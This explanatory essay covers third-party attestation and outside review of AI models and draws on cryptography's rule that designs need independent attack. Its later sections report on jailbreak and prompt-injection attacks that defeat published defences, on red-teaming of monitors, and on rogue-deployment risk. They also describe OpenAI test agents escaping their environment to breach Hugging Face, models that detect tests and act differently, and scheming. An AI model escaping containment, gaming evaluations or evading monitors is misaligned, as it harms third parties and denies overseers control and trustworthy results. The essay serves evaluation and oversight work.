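# Third-party attestation of AI models: why outside expert review is needed and how it could work

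## What third-party attestation of an AI model is

Third-party attestation of an AI model is a signed statement, from a body independent of the developer, that the model or the company's handling of it meets stated claims or requirements. Other industries have long had similar checks, such as independent laboratory tests of consumer products and outside accountants' reviews of company books, but the practice is new in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any paying customer, and that auditing in the demanding sense it proposes did not yet exist. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators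 test if an AI model is safe*. That wording allows them to choose either, although auditors and evaluators do different work and neither necessarily issues an attestation.

### Who makes the statement

The standard vocabulary comes from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. The requirements therefore have to exist first, and a person or body has to decide whether the evidence meets them. An attestation is issued only if the model passes, so an outsider who sees none cannot tell whether the model failed or was never assessed. An attestation is not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

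Suppose a developer called Ardley sells access to a chat model called Tern, and claims that the public version refuses at least 99% of requests for help with breaking into other people's computers. If Ardley signs a statement saying so, ISO/IEC call it a first-party attestation, or declaration. If a bank considering buying Tern runs its own checks and attests to the result, that is a second-party attestation, because the bank has a user's interest in the model. A third-party attestation comes from a body that is independent of Ardley and has no user's interest in Tern.

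Under these definitions, an outside consultant who works on Ardley's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators among their second-party examples, since regulators represent users. A government institute that tests models for the public's sake might therefore be a second party too. Writers on AI mostly ignore this possibility. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, treat the British and American government testing institutes as third parties.

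### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, accreditation

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An evaluator might send Tern several thousand requests, count the refusals and note which wordings get through, even if Ardley had made no claims about Tern.

In verification, the evaluator starts from the claim and checks whether it is true. Here the evaluator might rerun Ardley's own test and compare the results with the company's logs. ISO/IEC use the word only for claims about events that have already happened or results that already exist. For claims about future use they have a weaker term, validation, which means confirming only that the claim is plausible. An evaluator could therefore verify the claim "Tern refused 99 per cent of our test requests in August" but could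 only validate the claim "Tern will refuse 99 per cent of what people send it next year", which is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

An audit combines both kinds of work in a structured review against criteria established beforehand, and it ends in a report. Auditors of Tern would want the refusal figures. They would also want to know who at Ardley can switch off the filter that produces many of the refusals, and whether anyone records it when they do.

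All of this is still evidence-gathering. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to building assessment schemes, sharply separates it from the later steps of reviewing the evidence, making a decision and issuing the attestation. A test result applies only to the items tested, whereas an attestation can cover the whole object. Testing three thousand requests therefore establishes a fact only about those requests. Somebody has to judge that the sample was good enough to support a statement about Tern, and take responsibility for that judgement, which is why ISO/IEC treat the decision as the defining step.

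Certification is third-party attestation about a product, process, company or almost anything else one can set requirements for. The certificate is the public document that records the attestation, its scope and how long it is valid. Accreditation is an authority's attestation that the evaluator itself is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. If Tern's evaluator were accredited, that would be a reason to take the evaluator seriously, but it would not be evidence about Tern.

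A system card, the report that developers often publish with a new model, may include an outside evaluator's results. The card as a whole is still a first-party statement, because the developer decides what goes into it and issues it.

### METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude

The best-known confusion over these words concerns METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The earliest assessment listed in METR's *Featured Research* is from March 2023 and covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was then part of the Alignment Research Center, and some observers came to regard it as the companies' auditor. On 30 May 2024, Beth Barnes of METR published a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. She wrote that nobody should consider METR to have audited either model, and that the work consisted of informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research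 collaborations.

Her reasons follow the definitions closely. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation, let alone an audit. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4 but no way to fine-tune them, or train them further on particular tasks, to see what they could be made to do. OpenAI also did not provide the version it later released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. Both differences were relevant to the abilities being tested.

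No outside body had checked the released model, and none was free to object, so a reader would have been wrong to take this for an audit.

Companies have since given METR deeper access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' step-by-step reasoning. By the autumn, six METR researchers had employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The word "audit" is also in use again. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit can support, and count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. Three METR staff are among that paper's many authors, so this classification is not fully independent.

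### Statements by people and reports by processors

Computer engineers also use "attestation" for a report that some processors can sign with a cryptographic key, identifying the software and data loaded on them. Its full name, hardware attestation, is worth using to distinguish it from an evaluator's attestation. A hardware attestation could show that an Ardley server is running one exact file and no other, but not that the model in the file refuses anything. An evaluator's attestation may establish that the Tern in the laboratory refuses hacking requests without establishing whether customers are getting the same Tern.

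### What there is to examine besides the weights

An examination of Tern should cover more than its weights, the numbers that training produces. The product Ardley sells also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search or the ability to run code, and rules that route some requests to other models. Brundage and colleagues point out that changing any of these can alter the risk even if the weights stay the same. If Ardley relaxes a filter threshold, for example, Tern's refusal rate may fall below 99 per cent without any further training. Strong controls can also keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

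A developer usually keeps several variants of a model like Tern, including some with fewer restrictions for particular customers and some only for internal use. Companies also use new models internally for weeks or months before release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, which was in internal use for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. An attestation about the public version would have missed that period. For this reason, METR built its Frontier Risk Report around companies, and asked whether AI agents inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but that these would not hold up well against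 efforts to stop them.

Company practice matters too. A thief who copies Tern's weights can run them without the filters, so the refusal claim depends partly on Ardley's computer security, which no refusal test would measure. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits should focus mainly on the company as a whole. They are probably right about where the risk lies, and a statement about Ardley as a whole would be more relevant to the public than one about Tern's refusals. But it would also be harder to get right. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

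### From claim to withdrawal

The process that leads to an attestation and the one that follows it can each fail at any point. The first starts with the claim to be attested. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft recommends stating requirements as outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances, because two evaluators will interpret "safe to use" differently. Ardley's claim includes a number and meets this standard, but it may still be the wrong claim, since an attacker can keep asking and needs only one useful answer.

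Next, someone chooses the evaluator. If Ardley chooses and pays, it can look for a lenient one, and even a strict one will know that its next contract depends on Ardley. The field is also small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Reviewers also need access to the model and enough time to examine it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its public release, but it got four and narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for such work, 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies hold all the bargaining power.

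An evaluator can ask too few questions or the wrong ones. If Tern failed on exactly 1 request in 100, an evaluator who drew 299 requests at random would still see no failures about 5 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power 299 is roughly 0.05). So 299 straight refusals would support Ardley's claim at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, but only for requests like those in the sample, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings of the test. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, a worry that OpenAI's own researchers share. Mallen still thinks testing has some value, and that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit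 of some long-term goal.

Even when an examination is sound, the public may learn little from the statement that follows. METR's two large reports of 2026 show this problem, although they are not attestations in ISO/IEC's sense because METR did not certify that any company had met a requirement. In the Frontier Risk Report pilot, any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

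METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether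 its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, though seeing the evidence would be much better.

Reliance is the link that evaluators control least. Suppose the bank buys Tern because of a certificate, connects it to internal files and lets it run code. The certificate covered a public chat service, so the bank now relies on a statement about a different system. Financial auditors have faced a similar "expectations gap" for decades. The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise considerably less. A clear statement of scope on the certificate helps if people read it.

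The last stage is renewal or withdrawal. A certificate can carry an expiry date, or the issuer can keep it valid by repeating some of the checks at intervals, which ISO/IEC call surveillance. The issuer may also suspend the certificate or withdraw it permanently. ISO/IEC's draft advises schemes to decide in advance how much an object may change before it needs a fresh assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about an AI model can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that certificates lapse automatically after a material change, but concede that there is no consensus on what counts as material. An evaluator also has to learn of a change before acting on it. If Ardley loosens Tern's filter and tells no one, the certificate stays on Ardley's website, so a workable scheme must either require Ardley to report such changes or include monitoring that does not rely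 on Ardley's reports.

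## Why cryptographers require outside review

Cryptographers have long dealt with a problem like Ardley's: the maker of a system claims that it is secure, and customers cannot tell. Their rule is that nobody should rely on a cipher, or on a program that uses one, until capable outsiders have tried to break it and failed. The rule applies to honest makers as much as to dishonest ones. In outline, the argument for it is:

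1. A security flaw does not show in normal use.

2. Designers cannot find all of their own flaws.

3. Attackers will look for the flaws that remain.

Conclusion: only failed attacks by capable outsiders justify trust.

### Why testing and the designer's word are not enough

If a messaging program encrypts a text and the recipient's copy decrypts it correctly, this shows only that the program can reverse its own encryption. A program that replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet would pass the same test. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that normal beta testing cannot find security flaws, because a product can work as intended and still be completely insecure. A single flaw in the algorithm, the code, the random numbers or the procedures people follow can also be enough to compromise the whole system.

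Tests written for cryptography do better, but they also have gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes "test vectors", which are sample inputs paired with the outputs that a correct implementation of a cipher should produce. Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, point out that many test vectors contain only English letters and digits. Programmers in 1996, 2011 and 2012 therefore missed errors that appeared only with other characters. Two of those three errors were in code for Blowfish, a cipher that Schneier designed.

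Schneier's law, as first worded in *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1998), is that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The writer Cory Doctorow named the law in 2004 and stated it for security systems in general. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier quotes Charles Babbage's 1864 remark that everyone moderately acquainted with deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher nobody else can read. Schneier's own complaint is slightly different. He objects that people treat their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable.

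A designer's sincere claim that they cannot break their own cipher is poor evidence that it is secure. Designers fix the flaws they find before showing a design to anyone, so every cipher that reaches a customer, good or bad, comes from someone who can sincerely make that claim.

In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Wei Dai uses cryptography as a model of how people become overconfident. As an intern in a large software company's cryptography department, he had to examine a random number generator that someone in another department had invented and planned to put into a product. The inventor had rejected the standard advice to use an established algorithm. Dai had no experience attacking this kind of system, but he quickly found a clean attack, and the inventor gave up.

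Schneier gives some weight to a designer's opinion if the designer has a record of breaking other people's systems. His team spent over 1,000 hours attacking its own cipher, Twofish, including simplified versions of it, and he credited the cipher's strength to that analysis. He thinks a cipher is worth looking at if one of the world's best cryptographers designed it and cannot break it, but this is far from recommending that anyone use it.

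### What attackers know

The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Kerckhoffs's principle, as now stated, is that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Anyone who obtains a copy of a product can take it apart to learn its design, and replacing the design means replacing every copy, whereas users can change a key in moments.

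Cryptographers assume that attackers know a system's design (Kerckhoffs's principle) and that its designer can overlook flaws in it (Schneier's law). Attackers may find those flaws because they can study the design for longer than the designer did and without the same blind spots.

Outsiders' failure to break a cipher is stronger evidence that it is secure than the designer's own failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of new ciphers have a fatal flaw, and that a capable team has a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw if there is one. The designer's failure to find a flaw leaves the chance of one at 90 per cent, because designers propose only ciphers they have failed to break. But if ten teams attack the cipher independently and all fail, the chance that it is flawed drops to about 20 per cent (0.9 × 0.7¹⁰, divided by the same quantity plus 0.1). This result depends heavily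 on the teams being capable and independent, and on their actually having tried.

### What "don't roll your own crypto" forbids

The rule is usually shortened to "don't roll your own crypto". Dai explains in a footnote that it forbids deploying new cryptography before extensive review and a consensus that it is likely to be secure, but not inventing it. A ban on invention would stop all progress, since every established cipher was once new. Schneier likewise wants new designs to appear first in academic papers, then in demonstration systems, and only much later in products. In 1999 he estimated that the whole process takes five to ten years for an algorithm, and less for a protocol or a code library.

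The person who invents a cipher is often not the one who decides to deploy it. Paul Shields, a reader of Schneier's newsletter, wrote in 1999 that a designer may see a new algorithm as a learning exercise while a manager sees property to sell. In his youth, Shields wrote an encryption program that looked horribly insecure even to him, and such a manager put it into service. He added that if no competent person bothers to attack the product after a limited release, the business concludes that the risk is covered.

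The rule against rolling your own cryptography also applies to code. When a programmer writes a new implementation of a well-studied cipher, nobody has reviewed the new code.

### How a sound algorithm fails in code

An algorithm is a mathematical procedure, and an implementation is a program that carries it out. In *Cryptographic Design Vulnerabilities* (1998), Schneier compares people who focus only on the algorithm to a homeowner who plants one huge stake in the ground instead of building a fence, and hopes the burglar runs into it.

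Random numbers are the simplest example. A good cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a trillion per second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all. But the program has to pick a key, usually with a pseudo-random number generator, which stretches a starting value (the seed) into a long stream of random-looking bits. The same seed always gives the same stream.

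Now suppose the programmer uses the time of day, in seconds, as the seed. An attacker who knows the date of a message has only 86,400 seeds to consider. He can run the same generator on each one and try the resulting keys until the message turns into readable text. An ordinary laptop can do this almost at once, without breaking the cipher. The program still encrypts and decrypts correctly, and its keys look random to anyone who inspects them.

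Lazar and colleagues found programs that made this mistake by seeding their generators with the current time, the number the operating system had given the running program, or even a constant. At Debian, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, a maintainer damaged the seeding code while trying to silence warnings from a debugging tool. Further study of the cipher's mathematics would not have revealed any of these errors, so reviewers learn very little about a product by reviewing only the algorithm it uses.

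### Two studies of real vulnerabilities

To find out where cryptographic mistakes occur, Lazar and colleagues examined the 337 entries labelled "Cryptographic Issues" in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, from January 2011 to May 2014. They dropped 68, mostly bugs that could crash a program without exposing its secrets, and classified the other 269 by hand. Only 46 of these (17 per cent) were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The other 223 (83 per cent) were in individual applications, and mostly involved misuse of a library. In 79 of them, the application left sensitive data unencrypted. In another 42, it failed to check properly that it was connected to the right server, and in 25 it had a secret key written into its code.

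Judging by these figures, the usual advice to use a reviewed library instead of writing your own seems necessary but far from sufficient. Library errors still matter, because they harm the users of every program that depends on the library, not just those of one application. In 2014 Apple disclosed that a duplicated line in its library had made its devices accept false proofs of a website's identity for over a year, while they continued to connect to genuine websites as usual.

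*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) examined 312 vulnerabilities, cryptographic or not, that the US National Vulnerability Database published between 2010 and 2020 for eight open-source cryptographic libraries. Among those with a usable classification, 27.2 per cent were cryptographic errors and about 37 per cent were errors in handling memory. Heartbleed, the most notorious flaw of the period, was a memory error. A missing length check in OpenSSL, the most widely used library, allowed attackers to read the private memory of servers, and up to 66 per cent of websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public in April 2014.

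*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), the final version of the study, has somewhat different figures. Memory errors caused or worsened 48.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities in libraries written in C and C++. Across all the libraries, 27.5 per cent of vulnerabilities came from cryptographic design and implementation, and a further 19.4 per cent were side channels, where a program leaks secrets through something like the time it takes to run. Both versions suggest that a team reviewing a cryptographic library needs people who know how ordinary software goes wrong as well as cryptographers.

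A low count of published vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody reported the flaws. OpenSSL had 153 published vulnerabilities over the period, while LibreSSL and BoringSSL, two libraries that other groups built from OpenSSL's code in 2014, had six and one. But Blessing and colleagues traced 59 OpenSSL vulnerabilities across the three libraries and found that 44 also affected LibreSSL and 35 affected BoringSSL.

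Neither study compares software that outsiders had reviewed with software they had not, so neither tests the cryptographers' rule directly. They show that skilled people make serious mistakes that ordinary use does not reveal. Evidence on the comparison comes mostly from professional experience. Schneier reported in 1999 that his consulting firm analysed dozens of products a year and broke the vast majority of the proprietary systems. He was probably right about the pattern, but his clients were not a random sample, and he made his living from reviews.

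### Open review in the AES competition

In 1997 NIST began an open competition to replace DES, the American encryption standard, whose 56-bit key had become too short. The new standard would be called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). By the following year NIST had accepted 15 public designs and invited anyone to attack them.

NIST's cipher competition worked well as a review because it gave experts reasons to attack the entries. Schneier had explained that leading cryptographers look only at ciphers that are interesting, widely used or likely to yield a publishable result, and that he saw about two new amateur designs a week. When an unknown inventor posts a cipher online, usually nobody attacks it. NIST's 15 candidates were sure to get attention because one of them would protect a large part of the world's data. The entrants were also expert code-breakers with a reason to find flaws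 in rival designs. By October 1998, Schneier's team, which had entered Twofish, had attacks on two of the other submissions. NIST narrowed the field to five, chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000, and made it the standard the next year.

According to Schneier, Microsoft invented its own authentication protocol, hash functions and key-generation method for PPTP, a system for secure network connections, and all of them were badly flawed. It also used a known encryption algorithm in a way that negated its security. Because Microsoft had done the work internally, nobody outside knew this until Schneier's firm published an analysis in the summer of 1998, when PPTP was already part of Windows 95 and Windows NT. An open committee had been developing a rival, IPSec, since 1992. Its members proposed techniques, broke them and repaired them before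 the standard was finished. Two cases prove little, but outsiders found flaws in both systems, and they found most of IPSec's before customers relied on it.

Even the best algorithm can be misused. Lazar and colleagues cite a finding that 65 per cent of Android applications that used cryptography ran AES in its default mode, which is insecure.

### SIKE, a cipher that passed review for a decade

The hardest case for the rule is SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over a public line. Its designers based it on SIDH, a protocol from 2011, and meant it to withstand future quantum computers. On 5 July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round of another NIST competition, this time for quantum-resistant standards. Twenty-five days later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that broke it.

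SIDH hides each party's secret in a chain of steps from one elliptic curve to another. Finding the chain from its two ends alone seemed infeasible. But SIDH also requires each party to publish where the chain sends certain points, so that the other party can complete the calculation. Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, used those extra points to check guesses about small pieces of the secret. The attacker guesses the first few steps, glues two curves together into a more complicated object, and follows a path from it. The object at the end of the path splits back into two curves if the guess is right, and almost certainly does not if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore recover the key a digit or two at a time.

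On a single processor core, the attack broke the smallest version of SIKE proposed for the standard in about 62 minutes and the largest in under 21 hours. The same day, a participant posted the result to NIST's public forum under the title *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022). NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* soon gave others a second implementation. By late August, researchers had cut the time to minutes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022). NIST decided not to standardise SIKE, as SoS-VO's *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidate Cracked* reports.

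Defenders of open review can fairly count the breaking of SIKE as a success. Outsiders found the flaw while SIKE was still a candidate for standardization, so no one had to replace a standard already in use, and anyone could check the attack. A company that had developed SIKE privately might well have sold it without finding the flaw.

But the case also shows how little the preceding years had proved. StatNano (2022) quotes the cryptographer Christopher Peikert as saying that serious attacks usually come soon after a proposal or build up gradually, whereas attacks on SIKE went from essentially no progress in 11 to 12 years to a total break. This slightly overstates the change, because Castryck and Decru (2023), in their conference slides on the attack, list earlier attacks on unusual versions of SIDH and on certain ways of using it, though none threatened SIKE as NIST was considering it.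 The successful attack's central theorem dates from 1997, 14 years before SIDH. In principle, someone could have broken the protocol in the week it appeared, and nobody can rule out that someone did so privately.

Reviewers seem to have missed the attack for so long because hardly any of them knew the right mathematics. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz, quoted in *"Quantum-Safe" Crypto Hacked by 10-Year-Old PC*, suspected that fewer than 50 people in the world understood what the attack required.

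This affects the arithmetic above, which assumed that every team had the same 30 per cent chance of finding any flaw. Suppose instead that one flawed cipher in ten has a flaw that no team has the mathematics to see. After ten failed attacks, the chance that the cipher is flawed is then 53 per cent, not 20 per cent, and further attacks by similar teams can never bring it below about 47 per cent. SIKE's designers were experts, so a fairer calculation would start with a chance of a flaw below 90 per cent, but similar teams' failed attacks still could not reduce that chance to zero. Years of survival are evidence of security only to the extent that people with different and relevant skills spent those years attacking the cipher. Rainbow, a signature scheme that NIST had also considered, had also been broken a few months before SIKE, according to Feisty Duck's *The End of SIDH and SIKE*.

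### Does publication help attackers?

Opening a design to outsiders also lets criminals and spies study it. George Stults, another reader of Schneier's newsletter, made the best version of this objection in 1999. He argued that a famous cipher such as DES is worth so much to an attacker that special code-breaking hardware pays for itself. An agency that has to read a large volume of traffic will also give priority to the systems it knows, and may never get to an obscure one.

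Stults was right that obscurity can deter an attacker who has easier targets. It does much less against one who wants a particular company's secrets, and its protection fades as more people get copies of the product to take apart. The owner also cannot tell when that protection is gone. Schneier answered that secrecy adds nothing once a cipher is in wide use, and that in his experience unpublished ciphers were mostly very weak.

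He wrote that no single company "outside the military" can afford to evaluate a new algorithm alone. That exception matters because an agency with many expert code-breakers can have some of them attack the others' work. The US National Security Agency, for example, designed a cipher called Skipjack in secret and declassified it only in 1998 (Schneier, 1999). Serious review therefore doesn't strictly require publication, but publication is the cheapest way for everyone else to get it and the only way that lets users judge the review for themselves.

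The objection is stronger for a particular flaw in a product people already use. Publishing the flaw warns users, but it also helps attackers until everyone has installed the fix. Blessing and colleagues cite a study of 1,675 vulnerabilities by Eric Rescorla and others that found inconclusive evidence that the benefits of public disclosure outweighed the harm to security. This is a good argument for reviewing systems before release, when an attack harms nobody.

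### Do the "many eyes" look?

Bugs in open-source cryptographic libraries have often lasted for years, despite the common argument from supporters of open-source software that with enough people reading the code, somebody will notice any bug. Lazar and colleagues describe a flaw in GnuTLS, a free library on which hundreds of software packages depended, that left its identity checks broken for more than ten years. Among the 201 vulnerabilities that Blessing and colleagues could date in three open-source libraries, the median one was open to attack for 4.18 years. In Mozilla's library the median was over 12 years. These figures are lower bounds, because they cover only flaws that somebody eventually found and only the time until a repair was released, though users may have installed it later.

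OpenSSL released the faulty line behind Heartbleed in March 2012, and anyone could read it, but the flaw wasn't discovered until April 2014. Many more people then examined the code. Blessing and colleagues think this may partly explain why the version that introduced Heartbleed has more known flaws for its size than the other three versions they compared.

The objection therefore refutes the idea that publication is a kind of review, but not the cryptographers' rule that capable people must actually attack the system. A library that is published but unread fails that rule just as a secret one does. Someone has to arrange the attacks and usually pay for them. Schneier's firm needed a couple of days to review a simple product built from standard parts, and a week or two if the protocols were fairly new. A week was barely enough to get started on a new algorithm. NIST got the AES entrants to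 attack one another's designs by making them rivals. Programs that certify cryptographic products instead assign the work to designated laboratories.

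## Whether the argument holds for AI models

The cryptographers' rule does not automatically apply to AI models, although writers on AI safety have borrowed it for years. A cipher is a short mathematical procedure that anyone can write down and that works the same way whoever runs it, whereas an AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. The model may also detect signs that it is being tested.

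### Who carried the rule over

In *AI safety mindset*, an article from 2017 or earlier on the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied Schneier's law to schemes for making advanced AI safe. He thought that designers avoid looking hard for faults in their own ideas, even when they tell themselves to look. His example was the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected that an AI seeking to compress its sensory data would do science and make art. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI would do far better by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had apparently not searched for easier ways to meet his own criterion. Yudkowsky concluded that outside experts should examine safety schemes, even if some discoveries about building AI ought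 to stay secret.

He also thought the comparison had a limit, because a code-breaker is always an adversary, while an AI is one only if its designers have failed. He therefore cared more about designing an AI without harmful goals than about containing one that has them. Some critics reject the comparison altogether because a training process is not an adversary. They have a point about the mathematics of training, but people who want hacking instructions from a chat model like Ardley's Tern are adversaries.

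A related page, Arbital's *Show me what you've broken*, advises anyone who wants to demonstrate competence in AI alignment to start by exposing flaws in existing proposals. One commenter objected that this suits ciphers, where "we couldn't break it" is usually the best result available, but that researchers in most other fields, including alignment, can say much more. Another replied that people throughout computer security earn their standing by breaking widely used systems. The objection made sense for the mathematical proposals that alignment researchers often discussed then, since one can prove things about a formal design. It is weaker for today's models, because nobody can prove that Tern will refuse a request, and about the best evidence anyone can offer is that testers tried to get it to comply and failed.

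Wei Dai, whose essay on metaethics drew the same parallel, was more pessimistic about AI than about cryptography. A code-breaker can settle an argument by demonstrating an attack, as Dai did with his colleague's random number generator, but someone whose philosophical assumption has an ugly consequence can just accept the consequence. Philosophy also has no equivalent of the standard cryptographic libraries that amateurs can use. One reader asked why Dai warned people against devising their own metaethics but encouraged work on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works. Dai answered that fewer people had tried metaphilosophy, so it was more likely to produce a breakthrough that everyone could accept. Another reader suspected that the argument doesn't persuade people who expect AI systems to solve these questions for us.

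Dai's difficulty is serious for a claim like "Tern has good values". It matters much less for Ardley's claim that Tern refuses 99 per cent of hacking requests, because a long enough list of hacking requests that Tern complied with would refute it.

### Flaws that developers miss

Tern could answer millions of ordinary questions without anyone discovering that one odd wording gets hacking instructions out of it. In a talk quoted by Willison (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini warned that it is easy to make a model look aligned. The model refuses the obvious question, but users can ask the same thing in countless other ways.

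*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) provides the closest AI parallel to Schneier's law. It examines published defences against jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). The papers proposing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In the new study, strong attacks chosen separately for each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Designers commonly test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked against earlier models, so they can sincerely report that it works.

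Outside reviewers have also found gaps in companies' internal monitoring. METR lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, in which reviewers spent three weeks attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Both uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

Developers can also misread evidence they already have. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June its security staff traced suspicious activity to a test run, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its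 cyber tests on 7 July. The events that led to the break-in began the next day. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some could, in hindsight, have prompted an earlier response. No outside reviewer was watching, so the episode cannot show that one would have done better.

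Commercial pressure makes blind spots worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers pursue capability, speed and market position while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. OpenAI's launch of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a small example. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's listed hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. The listed score for a rival Anthropic model on a mathematics test dropped from 87.8 per cent to 78 before settling at 83.

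Not every change favoured OpenAI, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. The changes may well have come from haste rather than bad faith. But readers had little way to tell which hallucination figure was right, because the system card did not give the number of test items, as Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford noticed.

### Models that recognise a test

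Unlike a cipher, a model can sometimes tell whether a reviewer or a customer is using it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this ability, explains that the ability can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it has detected a test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests and less open about doing so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. An evaluator who looked only for unprompted remarks would have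 concluded that the problem was shrinking.

There is less evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The dangers may have been more obvious when the model suspected a test, which could explain the difference, and *SayDo* does not claim a systematic effect. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but it guessed that the test called for the action anyway and went ahead.

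*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, or pursue hidden aims, and then observed less covert behaviour. The same training made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may only mean that they behave when they think someone is watching.

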